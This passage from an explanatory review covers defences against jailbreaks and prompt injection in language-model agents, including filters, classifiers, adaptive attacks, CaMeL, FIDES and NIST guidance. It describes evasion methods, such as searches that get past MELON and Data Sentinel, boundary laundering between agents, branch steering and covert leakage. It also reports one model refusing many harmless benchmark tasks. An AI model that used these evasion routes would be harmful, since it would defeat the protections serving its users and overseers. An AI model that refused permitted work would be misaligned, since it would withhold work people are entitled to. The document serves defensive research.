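Robey and colleagues calculated *α* by assuming that a suffix fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. SmoothLLM's guarantee therefore covers only fragile attacks, while the guarantee for images needs no such assumption. A persuasive request in plain English usually still makes sense with a few typing errors. SmoothLLM reduced the success of one attack that uses readable prompts, but the near-zero success rates that Robey and colleagues highlight are for suffix attacks.

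### Filtering strange text

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, so they have high perplexity. *Baseline Defenses* tested a filter that rejects a prompt if any ten-token stretch exceeds a perplexity limit. The filter caught every GCG prompt in the test, but it also rejected about one in eleven ordinary requests. When the attacker's search also tried to keep perplexity low, only 20% of the suffixes passed, and they worked no better than a plain request.

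That result depended on the search methods attackers had in 2023. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes a search that discards every candidate prompt the filter would reject, and reports that it succeeded against a version of Llama 2 with strong safety training. This filter was also more lenient, since it let 99.9% of ordinary prompts through, but a stricter one would block more of those prompts.

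In Google's tests on Gemini, described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter detected unreadable attack text extremely well but did poorly on attacks written in normal language. The filter may also flag code, links and mathematics by mistake, because they have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 prompts altered by another automated attack and found that the alterations raised the maximum perplexity of only two.

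Several companies and research groups therefore trained classifiers to recognise attacks by their content. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models fine-tuned on harmless text and known attacks. They resemble the mail company's spam filter, but detect instructions instead of sales pitches.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve recent defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They criticised other evaluations for using old lists of attack prompts, or standard searches that ignored the defence. They used four kinds of attack, all of which repeatedly propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them:

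- **Gradient.** A version of GCG, which they used on only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model without safety training writes prompts and sees how the defended system responds. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that it writes better ones.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising prompts from a growing collection, using up to 800 queries per case.
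- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers ran the adaptive search against seven of the defences in AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent uses tools. They hid the attacker's text in the tools' output. The table compares the search with a fixed attack prompt that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

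| Defence | Fixed prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (special markers around text) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching (user's request repeated after outside text) | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
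| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (second run without the user's request) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless one and runs the agent again. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the outside text must have caused them. A search for ways around this check found text whose instructions applied only in the real run. These attacks succeeded in 95% of cases on an open Llama model when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

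The other five defences did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tried against circuit breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against a defence that adds an optimised safety prompt. The attacks on circuit breakers used ordinary text, so Schwinn's objection no longer depended on an unrealistic attacker. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and flags any text that stops the model from repeating the key. The attack got past this check by redefining the terms of the user's task instead of openly replacing the task.

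The reported attack success rate, above 90% for most defences, needs some qualification. For Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, Nasr and colleagues report a rise from as low as 1% with fixed prompts to above 95% with their search. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, which already resisted fixed attacks without it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed prompt succeeded against both defences more than 20% of the time. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded against the defended systems in 47% to 81% of cases. The researchers expected a larger search budget to raise those rates, but did not test this. The fixed prompt never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so even a useless defence would have appeared to block it every time on that model.

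People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 cases that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each case and the search ran only once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

The researchers left out defences in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack would fail by design in most of their cases. These defences restrict what the agent can do instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack.

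### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and two colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich (2026) point out that a decade of work has not solved even the problem of attacks that make small changes to images. They argue that the new problems with LLMs are worse in three ways.

Defences against jailbreaks are harder to compare than defences against altered images, partly because a jailbreak is meant to produce a "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the picture produces a wrong label, and researchers made defences comparable by limiting the change in each pixel value to 8 steps out of 255. There is no such limit on what a chatbot's user may write, and an attacker with an open model can also retrain it.

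Harm cannot be written as a formula for an automated search to maximise, and text does not change in small steps, so people still find better attacks than programs do. Developers cannot train a model against the worst case without a strong automatic attack. A robustness certificate also needs a limit on the input, because otherwise it has no defined set of inputs to cover.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. These judges make mistakes, and attackers can fool them. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get an almost perfect score because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update closed models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat an earlier test on the same version.

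Schwinn and colleagues add that researchers can no longer expose a flawed test by removing all limits on the attacker, because automatic attacks on language models often fail even without limits. A low success rate may therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack.

Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that this is probably true for average attacks, but most models still produce harmful answers under the strongest ones.

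Their case is weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. They acknowledge that the goals of prompt injection are often clear, since a program can check whether an agent sent an e-mail. Finding the strongest attack remains hard. They recommend that researchers who want to understand these weaknesses work on small, precisely defined problems.

### Classifiers that withstood 3,000 hours

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the strongest evidence against such pessimism. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to almost every question on a dangerous subject. A jailbreak that works only once is much less useful, because a person following a long technical process would need many reliable answers.

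The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution". It might allow questions about common medicines but forbid questions about obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of examples, which the developers also translate, paraphrase and disguise using known jailbreak techniques. They train two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears. After each token, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and cuts it off if the estimate gets too high.

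Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none got more than six answers with detail similar to that model's. One apparent success exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

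The prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the prototype, not this later version. In early 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues) presented a successor, which the British and American AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI had also attacked.

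These classifiers held when the ones that Nasr and colleagues tested did not, partly because their task was easier. They covered a narrow set of topics and checked the answers as well as the prompts, and an attacker had to succeed on most of ten questions instead of one. Participants still extracted some harmful information. Anthropic also kept some details of the system secret, and Rando and colleagues warn that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing such defences thoroughly.

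### What no filter can do

In 2022, Florian Tramèr proved a limit on detectors of altered images. *Baseline Defenses* summarises it as meaning that a strong detector should be as hard to find as a robust model. Suppose a classifier with a detector never rejects an original picture, and either rejects or correctly labels any picture that an attacker has changed by up to 8 steps per pixel. To label a picture changed by up to 4 steps, one can search all the pictures within 4 steps of it and use the label of any that the detector accepts. The search will always find one, because it includes the original, which the detector accepts. Every picture in the search is within 8 steps of the original, so the label must be right. Anyone with the detector could therefore build a classifier that resists changes of up to 4 steps.

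The search could take impractically long, so a practical detector might still exist even where a practical robust classifier does not. The proof also assumes that the attacker can change an input only by a limited amount, and that these changes do not affect its correct label. Prompts have no natural limit of this kind, so the result does not transfer directly to language models.

A language filter's limits depend on which text it checks. A filter that checks each message separately will pass a harmful request that an attacker has split into harmless questions. A filter that checks only the answer can miss harmful content written in a code that the prompt set up. Sharma and colleagues trained their prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but an attacker could still spread the harmless questions over several accounts.

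### Do more capable models resist better?

Public competitions offer the best comparison between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran with the British and American AI institutes and several developers. In it, 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Attackers controlled one piece of outside text, such as an e-mail. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a harmful action without mentioning it in its final answer to the user.

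Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest count as failures. Among submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded. Participants could also see the conversation beforehand, which a real attacker usually cannot.

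Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and the easiest to attack. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the adaptive search also succeeded more often against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model. Resistance seems to depend more on what a developer trains for. Meta SecAlign is a Llama model whose extra training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed prompt from 35% to 5%, but cut that of the adaptive search only from 100% to 96%.

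These results come mainly from 2025 models, many of which developers have since replaced. Gray Swan has held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) on a model from Reflection. Gray Swan has also added a bug bounty for attacks on agents in the form companies deploy.

### One success in many attempts

A rate of 0.5% or 1% sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

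1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 139 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 8.5% | 58.9% | 99.99% | 8 |

A defence that cuts the attack success rate from 8.5% to 1% would help a great deal against someone who sends the mail company one hostile message, but someone who sends a hundred would still have about a 63% chance of a breach, down from near certainty.

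Real attempts are not independent, and this can change the result in either direction. An average of 1% could mean that every case has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, or that one case in a hundred always fails and the others never do. In the second situation, repeated attacks on a safe case would never succeed. But attackers also learn from unsuccessful attempts. In Gray Swan's competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

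The competition run by Nasr and colleagues shows how much average and worst-case results can differ. On one office task, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded when the agent repeated the user's request after the outside text. A developer could fairly report an attack success rate below 1%, yet participants eventually broke every challenge.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a preprint from April 2026, tested nine defence configurations against a persistent attacker. The attacker was a language model that revised its methods after each response over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks in total. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the researchers had placed in them, Gemini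 and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds.

The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the true leak rate would probably be below 0.02%, though a different attacker might find a way around the check. Such a check works well when the programmer can specify what to withhold, such as a password. Writing one that recognises a misleading summary would be much harder.

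## 2023–2026: Limits on what a deceived system can do

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were mostly attempts to build a model that outside text could not fool. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could offer reliable guarantees, but thought developers could build a secure system around a model that attackers can still fool. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any damaging action.

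Security engineers have long treated ordinary programs this way, because they expect flaws in those too. Under least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, a program gets only the access it needs for its job. Under separation of duties, nobody can complete a risky transaction alone. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning set out formally in 1976, labels data to record who may read it or who wrote it, and anything computed from the data inherits the labels.

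Least privilege is the easiest of these to apply to an agent. When an employee asks the mail company's agent for a summary, the program can switch off the payment tool. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence in which the model chooses its tools before it reads any outside text. The defence cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. It can't help when a task needs both outside text and a dangerous tool, as paying an invoice does.

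### A planner that never reads the mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent in two. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If an employee asks for a summary of the latest message, the steps are:

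1. The privileged model asks for the latest message. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2.
3. The privileged model writes "Your latest message, summarized: VAR2". The controller replaces the name with the summary on the employee's screen.

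A hostile message can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the agent send mail, because the model that reads it can't send any. The privileged model may see an answer from the quarantined model only if the controller can check it, for example when the answer must be one of a few fixed categories. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to invoices. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, and another model then e-mails the matching files to the accounts department. A hostile file can at worst be wrongly classed as an invoice.

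Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The proposal also assumes the user can be trusted, but a user may paste in a stranger's text without reading it.

### Paying an invoice through CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found a further weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan hasn't changed.

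Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the developer or user can then set rules for each tool based on that record. For example, a rule might allow e-mail to be sent without approval only to a trusted address.

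Suppose an employee of the mail company asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier called Larch Timber. The privileged model might write:

```
message = get_message("Larch Timber", "latest invoice")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total?", message)
account = ask_reader("Which account should be paid?", message)
pay(account, amount)
```

Here `ask_reader` runs the quarantined model. The interpreter records that both the amount and the account came from an outsider's message. Suppose the company requires the employee's approval for a payment unless the account is on a supplier list that staff maintain. The table shows what different hostile messages would achieve.

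| The message contains | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the archive to an outside address | Nothing happens. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the model that read the instruction has no tools. |
| The attacker's account number | The account is not on the list, so the interpreter stops the payment and asks the employee. |
| The supplier's real account and an inflated total | The payment goes through, because the rule covers only the account. |
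| A false statement that the goods have arrived | The program doesn't use the statement. If the employee asks for a summary before paying, it may appear there as fact. |

A stricter rule would close the third gap by refusing any payment that uses a value from outside, but it would block every payment because the amount always comes from the invoice. A better program could take the account from the supplier list instead of the message, but somebody would still have to check the amount.

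That job usually falls to the employee. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the rules, and that constant requests for approval wear people down. Willison fears that people will end up approving everything. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest asking for approval only when an action changes something, with the strictest checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers. They work for a security company and tested their proposals only internally.

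Tallam and Miller also say that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the simulated office that Nasr and colleagues used, though they cite a different paper for this figure. They note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. The second model has the simpler job, so it can be smaller and cheaper. It could also run on the user's computer, in which case the company that supplies the planning model would never see the user's mail.

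### Labels for secrecy and trust

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that gives each piece of data two labels. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both can read the result, and the result counts as trusted only if both pieces were.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl may read the company's price list, and Ben, Carl and a supplier may read a message about delivery. Only Ben and Carl may then read a comparison that uses both. If a hidden instruction makes the agent try to send the comparison to the supplier, the program refuses because the supplier is not on the list of readers. A second rule blocks any important action if untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.

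An agent that read messages directly would soon be unable to do anything under these rules, because the first message would make everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data under variable names, much like the two-model pattern, but leaves trusted data visible to the planning model. It can also put a yes-or-no question to a quarantined model, such as whether a message asks for a meeting, and pass the answer to the planner. Costa and colleagues reason that this one-bit answer is too small to carry an instruction.

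FIDES was tested in AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack and, from a separate test, the number of successful attacks.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
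| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Adding FIDES to an unprotected agent using GPT-4o reduced the average share of tasks completed from 84% to 50%. A company deciding whether to add the protection would make this comparison. Costa and colleagues instead emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent with the same checks, or 16 points more with o1, a reasoning model.

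Many of the lost tasks were ones the rules were meant to block. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and prompt injection relies on the same behavior. Invoices are similar because they are payment instructions from a stranger.

The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues manually reviewed the successes against all the agents and removed those in which the program had blocked the action, the rules had allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text.

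FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, normally checks tool calls and treats the answer to the user as harmless. EchoLeak leaked data through an image in the answer, so a developer who wanted to stop that kind of attack would have to check answers too, which FIDES allows.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes information-flow control from defences that set rules for the agent's actions directly. People write the rules in some of these defences, but having a language model write them from the user's request saves work, though it may produce a rule that is too loose.

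### Tests on the models of 2026

An agent often hands parts of a job to other agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed that giving each agent its own CaMeL doesn't protect the group. They built three agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.2: one that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated the other two. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

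The first two steps were safe because neither the database agent's planner nor the coordinator's received the instruction. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planner therefore read the hidden instruction and added an e-mail to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because the text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to another.

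Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request that one agent sends another into instructions and data, which travel separately. The receiving planner sees only the instructions, which must not depend on any tool's output. They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks for each model and setting. Multi-CaMeL let no attack through on any model. The table shows the other results.

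| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
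| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest for the strongest models. Fable 5's figures support this if we exclude the many harmless tasks it refused, perhaps because it associated AgentDojo with attacks. On the remaining 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points, which is harder to call modest, but only 8 on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

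The test also couldn't show any benefit from CaMeL with GPT-5.5, because no attack succeeded even without it. The attacks were not adapted to the model, so the 0.0% success rate is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 would be safe without protection. CaMeL's protection against new actions depends on the program around the model, so it should hold up better than the model's own resistance as attackers improve.

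Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before it saw any data. If an invoice refers to a second document, an ordinary agent can fetch that document, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for the possibility. The planner also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add one to every tool.

The extra work may be worthwhile for routine jobs such as paying invoices, where a developer can predict the steps. It is much less suitable for open-ended requests.

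### Attacks that remain

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so they measured only whether outside text could make an agent take a new action. In that setup, the forged account number in the Larch Timber invoice would have gone straight to the payment tool.

An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps an agent takes. Suppose the program pays urgent invoices immediately and holds the others for a week. The attacker can't add a step, but can get an invoice paid immediately by sending a message that says it is urgent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of their guarantee.

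The interpreter itself can fail to track where a value came from. Suppose a program sets "needs review" to no, then changes it to yes if the quarantined model finds anything odd in a message. If an attacker writes a message that looks normal, the value stays "no". The interpreter may treat that value as trusted because the message never touched it, even though the message determined the result. Other researchers found this flaw in CaMeL, and it also affects multi-CaMeL.

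Information can leak through the pattern of an agent's actions too. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts an outside server a secret number of times. The agent sends no secret data, but the server's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak either. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would stop an agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders after it read confidential data.

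A label that marks data as untrusted has to stay with the data when an agent saves it to memory. If the agent saves a supplier's false bank account in its notes and the label is lost, the account will look trusted a month later. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the labels on stored results from one request to the next and doesn't show the contents to the planner. With the label kept, the payment rule could still catch the false account.

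None of these measures makes the content true. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that e-mails a user's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who controls a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second e-mail, but can change what the boss reads. PoisonedRAG's planted texts, which contain false facts and no instructions, would also get past these measures.

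### Would they have helped older systems?

A conventional spam filter has almost no privileges to take away, since it can only sort messages into folders. Even the strictest limit that FIDES applies to untrusted text, a single yes or no, would not stop a spammer, because one wrong answer delivers the message. Limiting a system's output protects against attackers who need more from it than a wrong answer.

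A company can still limit the harm a wrong answer does. A filter that moves suspected spam to a junk folder, where the recipient can look for lost mail, does less damage than one that deletes it. Staff can also review doubtful messages, but Nelson and colleagues' poisoned filter would have overwhelmed them, because it misclassified more than a third of legitimate mail.

Information-flow control would help more against poisoning. If the company recorded who sent each training message, it could limit how much any one source contributes. It couldn't exclude messages from strangers, because a spam filter has to learn from the spam they send.

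For a prediction service, the nearest equivalent of least privilege is to give customers no more information than they need. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a simple model without confidence scores, using about 2,050 queries. With a limit of 100 queries a day for each customer, this would have taken about three weeks from one account. But an attacker could open more accounts, as Anthropic says companies copying its models did, and the limit would also affect honest customers.

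Query limits do little against membership inference, because the attacker can prepare elsewhere and may need only one query about a person's record. Human review doesn't help with either attack, since each query looks ordinary and the service answers it correctly.

### One catalogue for three kinds of system

NIST plans to apply a single catalogue of security measures, its Special Publication 800-53, to all three kinds of system. The catalogue predates the recent growth of AI and includes measures for access rights, event logs and backups. An overlay selects measures from it for a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order told federal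 agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It describes two example systems, one that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The proposed measures include least privilege, input validation, output filtering, records of where components came from, and differential privacy. Several correspond to defences that researchers had tested on classifiers. For each measure, NIST plans to give the stage at which it applies and the number of the relevant attack in NIST's taxonomy.

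NIST planned to publish a general volume first, then volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, developers and, last, agents. It aimed to have drafts of the first two by June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. But the project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists only the concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. Companies may therefore have to wait until 2027 for the series' guidance on agents, although agents can do the most damage when deceived.

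NIST has moved faster on agents' identities. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published by Booth and three colleagues on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles for identifying agents and deciding what they may do. It followed a February concept paper that drew more than 600 responses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of its users and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and people should take part when the stakes are high. A system should decide what an agent may do independently of what the agent tries to do, and keep records that the agent can't alter.

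These principles would help the mail company find out which agent opened a file and on whose behalf. Many agents now use an employee's password or share an account, so the company might not be able to tell. The principles would also reduce the number of files a deceived agent could open.

Identity checks wouldn't show whose words caused the action. In EchoLeak, the assistant was working for an employee who had the right to read the data, so checking both the assistant's and the employee's identities would have let the request through. To refuse it, the system would also have needed a record that a stranger's message had influenced the answer. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and plans to test ways of applying them with commercial products.
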